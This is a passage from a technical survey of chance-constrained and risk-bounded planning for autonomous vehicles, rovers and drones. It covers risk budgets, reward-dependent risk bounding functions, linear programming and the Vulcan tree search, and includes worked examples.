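The risk-budget planner had the lowest cost of the three planners whose measured collision rates were within the limit, but its cost was less than 1% below that of replanning under a fixed limit. It used almost all of the allowed collision risk, whereas the fixed-limit planner left most of it unused. The optimistic planner had a lower cost but exceeded the limit.

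These differences are uncertain. Ten collisions in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 0.005 to 0.018. A planner with a true rate of exactly 0.01 would have 15 or more collisions about 8% of the time, so the optimistic planner may have stayed within the limit. The guarantee for the risk-budget planner comes from the proof, and the experiment mainly shows that the planner isn't overcautious.

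Huang and colleagues drew the other vehicle's movements from the same model that the planner used, so the trials also satisfied the assumption of correct predictions by design. The planning window was 25 seconds, as long as the run. The test therefore compares ways of accounting for risk but does not show how well the budget works when the window is much shorter than the run.

A second simulation used a risk limit of one in a million. By their estimate, this is roughly one collision per year of operation, about as often as human drivers collide in such yards. The vehicle had to turn left behind one truck while another approached. The approaching truck would turn right with probability 0.7 and go straight with probability 0.3. The risk-budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than that of replanning under a fixed limit, and it drove closer to the other trucks. The gain was much larger than in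 the first test, which suggests that the budget is most useful when the limit is strict and the traffic complicated.

No planner had a collision in 1,000 trials, but that is too few trials to verify a limit of one in a million. The result shows with 95% confidence only that the true collision rate is below about 0.003, which is 3,000 times the limit. Verifying the limit at the same confidence would take about three million trials without a collision. The optimistic planner, which has no guarantee, also had no collisions, and its cost was about the same as the risk-budget planner's.

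Huang and colleagues then ran the planner on a real 12-tonne truck, which had to turn right into an aisle while another truck approached. For safety, all the obstacles were virtual, including the parked trailers. The planner replanned 20 times a second and stayed within its risk budget. It used most of that budget at the turning point when the other truck turned across its path. The trial shows that the method is fast enough for a real vehicle and can cope with its imperfect steering and braking. It provides little evidence about the true collision risk, since the planner calculated the risk itself and no human driver was involved.

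The truck's limit had $\rho_0=10^{-5}$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$. If the planner adds $\delta$ each time it replans, as the algorithm prescribes, the 72,000 replans in an hour of operation add $72{,}000\times10^{-6}=0.072$ to the permitted risk. Even a small $\delta$ can therefore result in a loose limit when the steps are short.

### Preserving the probability of finishing safely

Wang and Gros avoid the union bound by working with the *mission-wide probability of safety*, which is the probability that every state from step 1 to step $T$ is safe. During the run, the planner can calculate the *remaining* probability, which covers only the steps still to come and depends on the present state.

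If the agent keeps to one policy, the remaining probability stays constant on average, as it did for the rover. This average counts runs that have already failed as zero. Among rovers still upright after the first move, the average is higher, at $0.9522/0.98=0.972$.

Replanning replaces the policy at every step, so Wang and Gros add a rule for the replacement. The planner calculates the probability $P_k$ that the old policy would finish safely from the current state. The new policy must finish safely with probability at least $\eta_kP_k$, where the engineer chooses each factor $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1 in advance. A solution always exists because the old policy meets this requirement.

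The rule also protects the mission as a whole. At each state that the agent might have reached, the new policy is at least $\eta_k$ times as likely to finish safely as the old one. The same must then be true on average, so one replacement multiplies the success probability of the whole mission by no less than $\eta_k$. If the first policy succeeds with probability $S_0$, the policy that results from all the replanning succeeds with probability at least

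$$S_0\,\eta_1\eta_2\cdots\eta_{T-1}.$$

The guarantee applies to the long-run share of missions that succeed. After an unlucky disturbance, the old policy may have only a 0.60 chance of finishing safely, and with $\eta_k=0.99$ the planner may then accept one with a 0.594 chance. If every $\eta_k$ equals 1, the rule is the whole-mission counterpart of reconditioning.

Wang and Gros simulated 100,000 missions of 11 steps for a system with a position and a velocity. They set $S_0=0.98$ and all ten factors to 0.99, which guarantees a success rate of at least $0.98\times0.99^{10}=0.886$. The actual rate was 0.9988.

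The large gap comes from how the planner solved each problem. It drew many random disturbance sequences, about 2,500 for the first plan, and looked for a plan that stayed safe in all of them. Such a plan is usually much safer than the limit requires. The update rule then keeps most of this extra safety because it bases each new requirement on what the old policy achieves, not on the original limit. The method removes the caution introduced by the union bound, but the sampling added considerable caution in this test.

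Wang and Gros's method keeps the policy feasible, but every plan must run to the end of the mission. They left planning over a fixed-length window to future work. The planner must also estimate $P_k$ by simulation, and the guarantee depends on that estimate being accurate.

### Budgets for fuel

A fuel or energy budget is easier to manage than a risk budget. *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (Siahkali, Hou and Gupta, 2026) considers a drone that has detected several heat signatures, one of which comes from a survivor. The drone must identify the survivor while keeping enough energy to reach any candidate it has not ruled out.

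They prove that if the drone has a plan that fits the remaining risk budget for every remaining candidate, it will still have one for each after the next step. When the drone carries out the first part of a plan, the budget falls by exactly the risk charged for that part, so the rest of the plan still fits. The result assumes that the drone moves exactly as predicted, that no step is charged a negative amount of risk, that every plan runs to the end of the mission, and that the list of candidates never grows.

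None of this carries over directly to risk. A drone can read its fuel gauge, but an agent that survives a dangerous action does not learn how dangerous the action was. When outcomes are random, bad luck can also raise a plan's remaining risk, so the rest of the plan may no longer fit the budget.

New measurements can also make a discarded candidate plausible again. If the planner then cannot find a plan within the risk budget for every candidate, it returns to a list that permanently excludes every candidate it has ever ruled out. This preserves feasibility, but the list may no longer contain the survivor, so a plan can stay within its budget and still fail at its task. In 100 simulated runs with Gaussian measurement noise, the best version reached the right target 53% of the time, compared with 33% for a planner that did not choose its route to gather information.

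*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) combines a running budget with backup trajectories, much as Huang and colleagues combine risk with an emergency stop. The ideal backup uses the least budget, and the method guarantees that total budget use stays within the limit for the whole run.

### When the predictions change

On the road, a plan often becomes infeasible because the planner changes its prediction of what another driver will do. Sung, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Recursively Feasible Motion Planning Under Uncertain Environments*, estimate how much the next prediction is likely to differ from the present one. They add a safety margin so that a position acceptable now will probably remain acceptable after the update. The margin is larger for positions further ahead, which more updates will affect.

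For a nine-step lane change, the planner was allowed a 0.10 probability of losing feasibility at any point, divided equally among 36 possible changes to the safe region. In 1,000 simulated lane changes, it kept a solution to the end in 99.2% of runs, compared with 88.2% for the same planner without the margin. However, the measured deviation from the intended path rose from 25.15 to 69.38 with the margin. The union bound over the 36 changes probably explains part of this increase, since the planner kept a solution much more often than the required 90%.

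Sung and colleagues also limit the risk of collision to 0.05 for the whole manoeuvre, divided equally among the nine steps. Each share is tied to a fixed time in the run, so replanning can't move risk forward and then use it again. As long as plans exist, the total collision risk stays within 0.05. If every loss of feasibility also counts as a failure, the total risk of failure is at most $0.10+0.05=0.15$.

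The guarantee assumes that the other vehicle's predicted positions follow a joint Gaussian distribution and that this distribution is the true one. It also assumes that the planner's prediction of what the other car would do after reaching a certain point stays the same once the car gets there. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that current prediction models do not fully meet these conditions. In their simulation, the other car's speed was Gaussian and independent at every step, so the result shows what the method can achieve with a good predictor but not how it would perform in real traffic.

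## When more reward permits more risk

Ayton and Williams let the limit on risk rise with the expected reward, unlike the fixed limits discussed so far. In their example, an underwater vehicle whose exact position is always uncertain searches the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, for interesting samples. With a low fixed limit, the vehicle stays away from obstacles even if the best samples are beside them, while a high one leads it close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better than safer ones.

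### The risk bounding function

A *risk bounding function* $\Delta$ gives the largest acceptable probability of failure for each level of expected reward. The planner has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[g\mid s_0,\pi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad er(s_0,\pi)\le\Delta\big(\mathbb{E}[g\mid s_0,\pi]\big),$$

where $g$ is the total reward of the run. A fixed limit is the special case in which $\Delta$ is constant. The limit depends on the reward expected at the start, so a vehicle may take a justified risk and still find nothing.

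Ayton and Williams require $\Delta$ to be nondecreasing and concave. Nondecreasing means that a higher expected reward never lowers the permitted risk. Concave means that each further point of reward raises the permitted risk by no more than the point before it. Their reason is that mission designers will accept more danger for a much better mission, but are unlikely to accept a lot more danger for a small improvement to a mission that is already good. In one experiment they used

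$$\Delta(x)=(1-e^{-0.4x})(0.015+0.001x).$$

This permits no risk for a reward of 0, a risk of 0.017 for a reward of 5, and 0.025 for a reward of 10. The first five points of reward raise the limit by 0.017 and the next five by only 0.007.

Because $\Delta$ is concave, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two policies that satisfy the limit also satisfies it. The risk of the mixture is the average of the two policies' risks, which is at most the average of their limits. By concavity, the average of their limits is at most $\Delta$ of the average reward, which is the mixture's limit.

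### Why the minimum risk no longer decides feasibility

Under a fixed limit, a planner can check the end of its window with the minimum future risk $U$. Suppose instead that $\Delta(x)=0.01x$ and that the agent has two ways to continue:

| Continuation | Expected reward | Risk | Permitted risk | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | no |
| bold | 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | yes |

A planner that considers only the lowest-risk continuation finds no feasible policy, even though the bold continuation is feasible. An emergency stop, the kind of fallback engineers usually choose, has low risk but earns almost nothing, so its reward may be too small to permit the risk the agent takes before stopping.

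A planner can still use the minimum risk to rule plans out. If the minimum risk exceeds $\Delta$ of the highest reward the agent could earn, no continuation is acceptable. The planner can also certify a plan with a single fallback policy if it knows that policy's reward and risk, but relying on one policy will make it reject some plans that a different continuation would have made feasible. To avoid this, it needs to know every useful combination of reward and risk at the end of the window.

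Call a pair $(v,d)$ *achievable* from a state if some policy earns an expected reward of at least $v$ from there with a risk of at most $d$. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, estimate sets of such pairs during a tree search, for problems with a fixed limit on expected cost. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the run. For an action $a$, the planner takes one achievable pair $(v_{s'},d_{s'})$ from each safe successor $s'$ and combines them:

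$$v=\bar R(s,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'},\qquad d=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}p(s'\mid s,a)\,d_{s'} .$$

Here $\bar R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The planner repeats this for all combinations and all actions, then discards any pair that another pair, or a random mixture of pairs, matches or beats in both reward and risk.

For the rover on firm ground, the gentle route gives the pair (4.95, 0.01) and the steep route (7.76, 0.03). In the sand, staying put gives (0, 0) and driving on gives (4.5, 0.10). Combining them produces the rover's four policies. The planner can discard gentle-and-drive-on, because steep-and-stay earns more at a lower risk, which leaves three pairs:

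| Policy | Expected reward | Risk | Permitted by $\Delta(x)=0.01x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| gentle, stay | 3.86 | 0.0278 | 0.0386 |
| steep, stay | 6.05 | 0.0434 | 0.0605 |
| steep, drive on | 6.95 | 0.0634 | 0.0695 |

These pairs depend only on the rover and its surroundings, so the planner can compute them once and then apply any risk bounding function. The best of these policies is steep-and-stay under the fixed limit of 0.05 and steep-and-drive-on under $\Delta(x)=0.01x$.

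Storing whole sets slows the search. In a small grid maze, Kurečka and colleagues' planner completed 324 simulations per step, while RAMCP, which keeps single averages, completed 2,580 in the same time. But their planner met its limit much more often than RAMCP and earned similar or higher rewards. In a simulation of Manhattan traffic with about $10^{21}$ states, its measured average cost was within the limit in about 74% of the test configurations, and it passed a looser statistical test that allowed an excess of 0.05 in all of them. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for any margin chosen in advance, enough search keeps the expected cost from exceeding the limit by more than that margin. All of these results are for fixed limits.

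### How a safe branch can justify a dangerous one

Under a fixed limit, the risk an agent may take in one branch already depends on the risk it would take in the others. When the limit $\Delta$ rises with reward, the allowed risk also depends on the reward in those other branches. Ayton and Williams note that an action in one branch can make more risk acceptable in another, largely unrelated branch.

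Let $\Delta(x)=0.004x$ and suppose that two branches are equally likely. In the first, the agent is considering a choice with a reward of 2 and a risk of 0.05. The second is completely safe. The total risk is $0.5\times0.05=0.025$, and whether this is acceptable depends on the reward in the safe branch:

| Reward in the safe branch | Expected reward overall | Permitted risk | Total risk | Allowed? |
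|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.024 | 0.025 | no |
| 12 | 7 | 0.028 | 0.025 | yes |

Under $\Delta(x)=0.01x$, the rover's gentle-and-drive-on policy is just infeasible, with a risk of 0.0478 and a limit of 0.0476, but steep-and-drive-on is feasible. The rover may therefore drive out of the sand only if it would have taken the more dangerous route on firm ground. Under the fixed limit of 0.05, it could drive out only if it would have taken the gentle route, because the steep route left too little of the limit for driving on.

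### What a replanner has to carry forward

Suppose the safe branch offers 12 points and the agent plans to make the dangerous choice in the other branch. The agent plans again once it sees which branch it is in. If it is in the safe branch, it can break the overall limit in two ways.

The planner can apply $\Delta$ afresh. If the safe branch also offers 13 points at a risk of 0.05, the planner accepts, because $\Delta(13)=0.052$. The overall expected reward is now 7.5, which permits a risk of 0.03, but the total risk is $0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.05=0.05$.

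The planner can also earn too little. With a short window, it might take 3 points immediately without noticing that this forfeits the 12. The overall expected reward then falls to 2.5, which permits a risk of 0.01, while the total risk is still 0.025. Taking the 3 points breaks the limit even though it carries no risk, because the dangerous choice in the other branch was allowed only when the expected reward included the 12 points.

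The planner therefore has to give each branch a *reward floor* and a *risk ceiling*. Ayton and Williams do not state such a rule, but it can be derived by extending the drone's promised limits to reward. At the start, the planner chooses an achievable pair $(v_0,d_0)$ with $d_0\le\Delta(v_0)$. Later, with a current floor $v$ and ceiling $d$, it may take action $a$ if it can find an achievable pair for every safe successor such that

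$$\bar R(s,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}p(s'\mid s,a)\,d_{s'}\le d .$$

The pair promised to the state that the agent reaches becomes its new floor and ceiling. Some action always qualifies, because the current pair is achievable and the policy that achieves it supplies both an action and the next pairs. (If that policy chooses at random, the random choice counts as an extra step.) Working backwards from the end, as for the drone, shows that the agent's expected reward is at least $v_0$ and its risk at most $d_0$. Since $\Delta$ is nondecreasing,

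$$er(s_0,\pi)\le d_0\le\Delta(v_0)\le\Delta\big(\mathbb{E}[g\mid s_0,\pi]\big).$$

The example rules out both mistakes by giving the safe branch a floor of 12 and a ceiling of 0, and the dangerous branch a floor of 2 and a ceiling of 0.05.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) uses reward floors, which it calls *value demands*. The agent chooses an action together with a demand for each possible successor, and tries to meet its current demand at the lowest cost. The agent doesn't need a separate cost ceiling, because the planner has already computed the lowest cost of meeting each demand. For a fixed budget, the agent starts with the largest demand it can meet within the budget. The same calculation works for a risk bounding function if the planner compares the lowest risk of meeting each demand $v$ with $\Delta(v)$.

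Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, instead pass a cost ceiling from each step to the next. Their policy takes the current cost budget as an input and outputs an action and the next budget. A neural network predicts the reward and cost of each choice, so the method can handle continuous states without storing a separate set of reward-cost pairs for each one. The learning rule is not guaranteed to converge, although it did in their experiments on simulated dialogue and driving. When the limit is fixed, low earnings do not reduce the permitted risk, so the agent can pass on the budget alone.

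One number is also enough when $\Delta$ is linear. If $\Delta(x)=\alpha x+\beta$, the limit becomes

$$er(s_0,\pi)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid s_0,\pi]\le\beta .$$

Each action now has a combined cost of $r(s,a)-\alpha\bar R(s,a)$, which is negative when $\alpha$ times the reward exceeds the risk. With $\alpha=0.004$ and $\beta=0$, the dangerous branch has a combined cost of $0.05-0.008=0.042$. If the safe branch has a reward of 12, its combined cost is $-0.048$, so the average is $-0.003$ and the plan is allowed. If the reward is 10, the safe branch's combined cost is $-0.040$ and the average is $+0.001$, which is above the limit of 0.

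The lowest combined cost that any policy can achieve from a state then takes the place of $U$:

$$W_t(s)=\min_a\Big[r(s,a)-\alpha\bar R(s,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}p(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

The lookahead test and the promised limits work as before, with $W$ instead of $U$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the combined cost is $0.01$ for the cautious continuation and $-0.01$ for the bold one, so the planner correctly uses the bold one as its fallback.

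This shortcut fails if $\Delta$ is curved, because a tangent to $\Delta$ touches it at one level of reward and lies above it at others. A replanner that tracked only the combined cost for that tangent could end up at a different expected reward, where the tangent permits more risk than $\Delta$ does.

A reward-dependent limit also makes errors in the predicted reward a safety problem. Under a fixed limit, overestimating the reward leads at worst to a poor choice among feasible policies. Under $\Delta(x)=0.01x$, overestimating it by 2 points raises the permitted risk by 0.02.

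*Measurement Maximizing Adaptive Sampling with Risk Bounding Functions* (Ayton, Williams and Camilli, 2019) shows that replanning under such a limit is nevertheless possible for a vehicle that collects measurements while unbounded disturbances push it off course. The planner solves a sequence of approximate problems, chosen so that the policy the vehicle actually follows satisfies the limit, and it does not have to plan for every possible measurement. In tests with real seabed depth data and simulated measurements, the vehicle took dangerous actions only when the reward justified them, and repeated simulations confirmed that the failure bounds held.

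### Exact solutions by linear programming

If a computer can list every history, linear programming finds the best randomised policy. Brázdil and colleagues use such a program on their search trees. Let $y_{h,a}$ be the probability that the agent reaches the safe history $h$ and then takes action $a$. These probabilities must be nonnegative and consistent with each other:

$$\sum_a y_{h_0,a}=1,\qquad \sum_b y_{h',b}=p(s'\mid h,a)\,y_{h,a},$$

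where $h_0$ is the starting history and $h'$ is the history $h$ followed by $a$ and $s'$. The expected reward and the risk are both weighted sums of these probabilities:

$$X=\sum_{h,a}y_{h,a}\bar R(h,a),\qquad er=\sum_{h,a}y_{h,a}\,r(h,a).$$

The planner maximises $X$. A fixed limit adds one linear constraint, $er\le\delta$, and a linear risk bounding function adds $er\le\alpha X+\beta$.

A curved $\Delta$ needs several linear constraints. Any concave function is the minimum of its tangents, so the limit is equivalent to

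$$er\le\alpha_iX+\beta_i\quad\text{for every tangent } i .$$

A computer can use only a finite number of tangents, and these permit slightly too much risk between the points where they touch the curve. For the function from the vehicle experiment, the tangent at a reward of 5 is about $0.0076+0.00195x$. At a reward of 10, this tangent permits a risk of 0.027, while $\Delta$ permits only 0.025. The planner can solve the program, check the result against $\Delta$ and, if the risk is too high, add a tangent at that reward and solve again. It can instead replace the curve with straight lines between points on it, which never permit too much risk within the range of rewards they cover.

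Ayton and Williams remark that general concave functions require linear approximations, and that adding binary variables makes these approximations more accurate but the program harder to solve. A concave upper limit on risk, however, can be approximated without binary variables, because the agent has to satisfy every linear constraint at once. The program does need binary variables to force the policy to be deterministic, one for each combination of state and action, whatever the shape of $\Delta$.

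The randomised problem is easier because the region a concave $\Delta$ permits on a graph of reward against risk is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) treats the general problem of finding a mixture of policies whose expected measurements lie in a convex set.

According to a theorem cited in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), a problem with one linear constraint has an optimal solution that chooses at random, at the start, between two deterministic policies that differ in only one state. The rover did this under the fixed limit of 0.05, mixing steep-and-stay with steep-and-drive-on, which differ only in the sand. Two policies are also enough for a curved $\Delta$, however many tangents the planner uses, because the best point lies on the edge of the set of achievable pairs,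 and each straight piece of that edge connects two deterministic policies.

Ayton and Williams object more strongly to the program's size, since it needs the reward and risk of every action before solving can start. They tested several linear programming methods on a small gambling problem, in which a player chooses up to nine times among three machines that may break. None finished within two hours. Brázdil and colleagues report that an earlier planner, which repeatedly solved linear programs over the whole state space, had been tested on at most 752 states. They still recommend that planner over their own faster method when guarantees matter most.

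### When a penalty can replace the limit

In the earlier three-action example, no penalty $M$ for failure led the agent to the best permitted action. Ayton and Williams originally gave that example the limit $\Delta(x)=0.004x$:

| Action | Reward | Risk | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 5 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| $a_2$ | 6 | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| $a_3$ | 10 | 0.05 | 0.040 |

The best single action within the limit is again $a_2$, but the planner still never chooses it. At $M=125$, where the planner switches from $a_3$ to $a_1$, both of those actions are worth 3.75 after the penalty, while $a_2$ is worth only 3.5.

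The result changes if the agent may choose at random. An even mixture of $a_1$ and $a_3$ has an expected reward of $0.5\times5+0.5\times10=7.5$ and a risk of $0.5\times0.01+0.5\times0.05=0.03$. The limit for a reward of 7.5 is also 0.03, so the mixture is feasible and earns 1.5 points more than $a_2$. It is in fact the best policy of all. If the agent chooses $a_3$ with probability $q$, the limit requires

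$$0.01+0.04q\le0.004(5+5q),$$

which means $q\le0.5$. The penalty method therefore misses the best policy in this example only because Ayton and Williams require a deterministic one.

More generally, *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning, explains that a fixed penalty can reach only the points of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope. Here $a_2$ lies inside the envelope, because choosing $a_3$ a quarter of the time and $a_1$ otherwise has the same risk of 0.02 and earns 6.25. Finding out whether the desired point is reachable would require solving the constrained problem first.

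Even for randomised policies, a penalty doesn't determine the proportions in which to mix deterministic policies. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* proves that at the right penalty, any mixture of the best deterministic policies is equally good for the penalised problem. With $M=125$, the even mixture therefore scores the same as always choosing $a_3$, which breaks the limit. The planner has to use $\Delta$ again to find the right mixture.

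This also allows dynamic programming with a curved $\Delta$, which Ayton and Williams say is not directly possible. For each value of $M$, dynamic programming finds a policy at a corner of the set of achievable pairs. The planner can vary $M$ until it finds two neighbouring corners, one within the limit and one beyond it, and then mix their policies so that the risk exactly equals $\Delta$.

Finding a good penalty can be slow. Kurečka and colleagues compared their planner with CC-POMCP, which adjusts its penalty during the search. In the Manhattan task, CC-POMCP stayed within the cost limit more often, but it refused almost all jobs and in some cases earned a tenth as much as their planner. They attribute its low rewards mainly to how slowly it adjusts the penalty.

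### The price of a deterministic policy

The drawback of the even mixture is that the agent takes $a_3$ half the time, although that action's risk of 0.05 exceeds the 0.04 its reward permits. The coin flip gives the agent no information that would make $a_3$ more acceptable. The mixture satisfies the limit only because the calculation includes the runs in which the coin would have landed the other way.

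There are also practical objections to randomised policies. Ayton and Williams cite arguments that they are hard to carry out reliably, especially with several agents. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. In the three-action example, avoiding randomness lowers the reward by 1.5 points, a fifth of the mixture's reward.

Planning without random choice also takes more computing time. Suppose an action has 20 possible successors, each with two achievable pairs. A deterministic planner may have to consider $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. If the agent may choose at random, each successor contributes one straight segment to the edge of the combined set, which then has at most 21 corners. McMahan shows that choosing the best demands for a deterministic policy is as hard as the knapsack problem, where one picks the best items that fit within a weight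 limit.

McMahan makes the problem manageable by rounding the demands. For a fixed limit on expected cost, his algorithm finds a deterministic policy that stays within the limit and comes as close as desired to the best reward, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the required accuracy. The algorithm covers this chance constraint because failure ends the run, so the probability of failure is an expected cost. It does not cover chance constraints in general. When the limit depends on reward, the planner may permit too much risk if rounding makes the predicted reward too high, so it should apply $\Delta$ to a reward that the policy is certain to reach.

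Even a polynomial-time algorithm is too slow for Ayton and Williams' largest problem. Their Vulcan search therefore uses a test that it can apply to each history separately, although this loses some reward.

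## Testing every history against the reward-dependent limit

Ayton and Williams search to the full horizon, but they replace the limit on the whole policy with a separate test of each history. If every safe history that a policy can produce passes, the policy satisfies the risk bounding function $\Delta$. The planner can then choose an action in one branch without knowing what the agent would do in the others, much as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

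### The risk of a single history

Take a history $h$ that stays safe to the end of the run, and let $r_t$ be the probability that its action at step $t$ would have led straight to failure. The probability of surviving all of these risks is

$$q(h)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-r_t).$$

The *sequence execution risk* of the history is

$$ser(h)=\frac{1-q(h)}{q(h)}=\frac1{q(h)}-1 ,$$

and for a history that ends in failure it is zero. Two actions with a risk of 0.01 each give $q=0.99^2=0.9801$, so

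$$ser=\frac{0.0199}{0.9801}\approx0.0203 .$$

The numerator, 0.0199, is the probability of failing at one of the two steps. The denominator makes up for the failed runs, which count as zero in the average. If the agent takes these two actions in every run, 98.01% of runs stay safe, so the average over all runs is $0.9801\times0.0203=0.0199$, the true probability of failure. Without the denominator, the average would be 0.0195, which is too low.

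Ayton and Williams count failed runs as zero so that an agent can take a large risk early to earn a later reward. When a run fails at the first step, the agent has taken the risk and earned nothing. If such a run also had to pass the test, it usually wouldn't, and the planner would have to rule out the whole policy.

For the rover's steep-and-stay policy, the histories are:

| History | Probability | Sequence execution risk |
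|---|---|---|
| firm ground, steep route, safe | 0.7566 | 0.0520 |
| sand, stay put | 0.2000 | 0.0204 |
| tips over | 0.0434 | 0 |

The average is $0.7566\times0.0520+0.20\times0.0204=0.0434$, which is the execution risk of the policy.

### Why the test guarantees the limit

This agreement holds for every policy. Ayton and Williams prove it by induction, working backwards from the end of the run, but there is a shorter argument. Dividing the probability of a safe successor by $1-r_t$ gives its probability on the condition that the agent survives the step. If $p(h)$ is the probability of a whole safe history, then $p(h)/q(h)$ is the probability it would have if the agent survived every step. These conditional probabilities add up to 1, so

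$$\mathbb{E}[ser]=\sum_{h\ \text{safe}}p(h)\left(\frac1{q(h)}-1\right)=1-\sum_{h\ \text{safe}}p(h)=er(s_0,\pi).$$

The argument holds only if every action leaves some chance of survival. An action that is certain to fail produces no safe histories to test, so the planner has to exclude such actions separately.

The test compares each history's risk with a reward $f(h)$:

$$ser(h)\le\Delta\big(f(h)\big).$$

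The planner may use any function $f$ whose average under the policy is no higher than the policy's expected reward $\mathbb{E}[g]$. If every safe history passes, then

$$er(s_0,\pi)=\mathbb{E}[ser]\le\mathbb{E}[\Delta(f)]\le\Delta(\mathbb{E}[f])\le\Delta(\mathbb{E}[g]).$$

The first inequality is the test averaged over all histories. Failed histories pass the test automatically because their sequence execution risk is zero and $\Delta$ is never negative. The second is Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. The third holds because $\Delta$ is nondecreasing. Together they give the original limit on the whole policy, although the planner tested only one history at a time.

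### Which reward to compare the risk with

If $f$ is the reward actually earned in a history, which is the obvious choice, a single unlucky outcome can rule out a good action. For example, let $\Delta(x)=0.004x$, and consider an action that fails with probability 0.01, earns 10 points with probability 0.89 and earns nothing with probability 0.10. Its expected reward is 8.9, which gives a risk limit of about 0.036, well above the action's risk of 0.01. But the limit is 0 for the safe history with no reward, so that history fails the test and the planner has to discard the action.

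Ayton and Williams therefore use averaged rewards, so that for each action in the history, $f$ includes the reward expected before the action's outcome is known. Every safe outcome in the example then counts as 8.9 points and passes. Over the whole policy, these averages have the same expected total as the actual rewards, so the proof still applies. The planner must compute the reward of every outcome of an action, including outcomes it never samples, which is slow when each reward takes a long time to compute.

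### Feasible policies that the test rejects

A policy can satisfy the overall limit even if some of its histories fail the test. Under the fixed limit of 0.05, steep-and-stay is feasible, with an average risk of 0.0434. But its history on the steep route has a sequence execution risk of 0.0520, so the planner rejects the policy. The history in the sand uses less than half of its allowance, but the unused part can't be applied to the steep route. The best policy that passes is gentle-and-stay, which earns 3.86 points instead of 6.05, a loss of 36%.

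The test is slightly too strict even when there is only one safe history. An action with a risk of exactly 0.05 satisfies a limit of 0.05, but it fails the test because its sequence execution risk is $0.05/0.95 \approx 0.0526$. The discrepancy arises because the proof also allots risk to failed runs, where it goes unused. It is negligible when the risk limit is low.

When the limit depends on reward, the test can leave the planner with no policy even though feasible ones exist. Under $\Delta(x)=0.01x$, three of the rover's four policies are feasible. In the sand, staying put earns nothing and so permits no risk, but the first move already carried some. Driving on has an expected reward of 4.5, which permits a risk of 0.045, but its history has a sequence execution risk of 0.134. Both actions fail, so the planner also has to discard the first move. Averaging rewards doesn't help here because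 it removes only the variation in each action's reward, and the rover's bad luck is ending up in the sand.

The theorem allows other choices of $f$ that would help. For example, the planner could set a target $v$ for the expected reward, test every history against the fixed limit $\Delta(v)$, and accept the policy only if it earns at least $v$. With a target of 6.05, the limit is 0.0605 and steep-and-stay passes. The planner may have to repeat the search for several targets. Before accepting a policy, it must also compute that policy's expected reward accurately.

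The test also prevents the planner from using reward in a safe branch to allow a dangerous choice in another. In the earlier example with two equally likely branches, a reward of 12 in the safe branch allowed a choice worth 2 points at a risk of 0.05 in the other. The test limits that choice's risk to $0.004\times2=0.008$, so the planner rejects it regardless of the reward in the safe branch.

Brázdil and colleagues criticize Ayton and Williams for considering only deterministic policies, since randomised ones can achieve more. But allowing randomised policies would not help if the test stayed the same. Each history passes or fails regardless of how probable the others are, so the agent gains nothing by mixing permitted actions instead of always taking the best one.

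### How Vulcan searches

The simplest algorithm based on the test is VulcanFS (FS stands for forward search). It generates every history up to the full horizon, gives those that fail the test a value of minus infinity, and works backwards, choosing the action with the highest expected reward at each point. An action with even one unacceptable outcome also gets a value of minus infinity, so the planner never chooses it. VulcanFS considers each history only once, so in the five-step problem from earlier it considers about 250,000 histories instead of $7\times10^{72}$ policies.

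Larger problems have too many histories even for this, so Vulcan uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates random runs and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. It chooses which action $a$ to try after a history $h$ by maximizing

$$\tilde Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_h}{N_{h,a}}} .$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is the current estimate of the reward still to come, $N_h$ is the number of runs through $h$, $N_{h,a}$ is the number of those runs that tried $a$, and $c$ is a constant the user chooses. The second term is a bonus that is larger for actions the search has tried less often. With $c=1$ and 100 runs, an action tried 90 times gets a bonus of 0.23 and one tried 10 times gets 0.68. The search therefore tries the second action next unless its estimated reward is lower by more than 0.45.

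Vulcan proceeds as follows:

1. Simulate a run from the start to the full horizon. Choose actions by the rule above, or by a default policy after a history that the search has not met before, and draw each outcome at random. Keep every state in memory.
2. Apply the test to the finished history. If it passes, update the counts and reward estimates along it.
3. If it fails, delete its last action and try another from the same point. If no actions remain there, delete the action that led to that point, and so on back towards the start.
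4. Repeat until the time runs out. If no action remains at the start, report that there is no solution.
5. Clean up the policy by checking outcomes that the search never sampled.

The cleanup is necessary because the search may have sampled only three of an action's four possible outcomes. Vulcan applies the test to the history up to the fourth outcome. If that history fails, Vulcan deletes the action and substitutes the next best one from the same point. It reconsiders earlier choices only if it has deleted every action that could follow them, because reconsidering them could require a lot of new computation just when the planner is supposed to finish.

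The cleanup can also be too strict. A history in which the risk comes early and the reward comes late may fail the test halfway through, even though it would have passed at the end.

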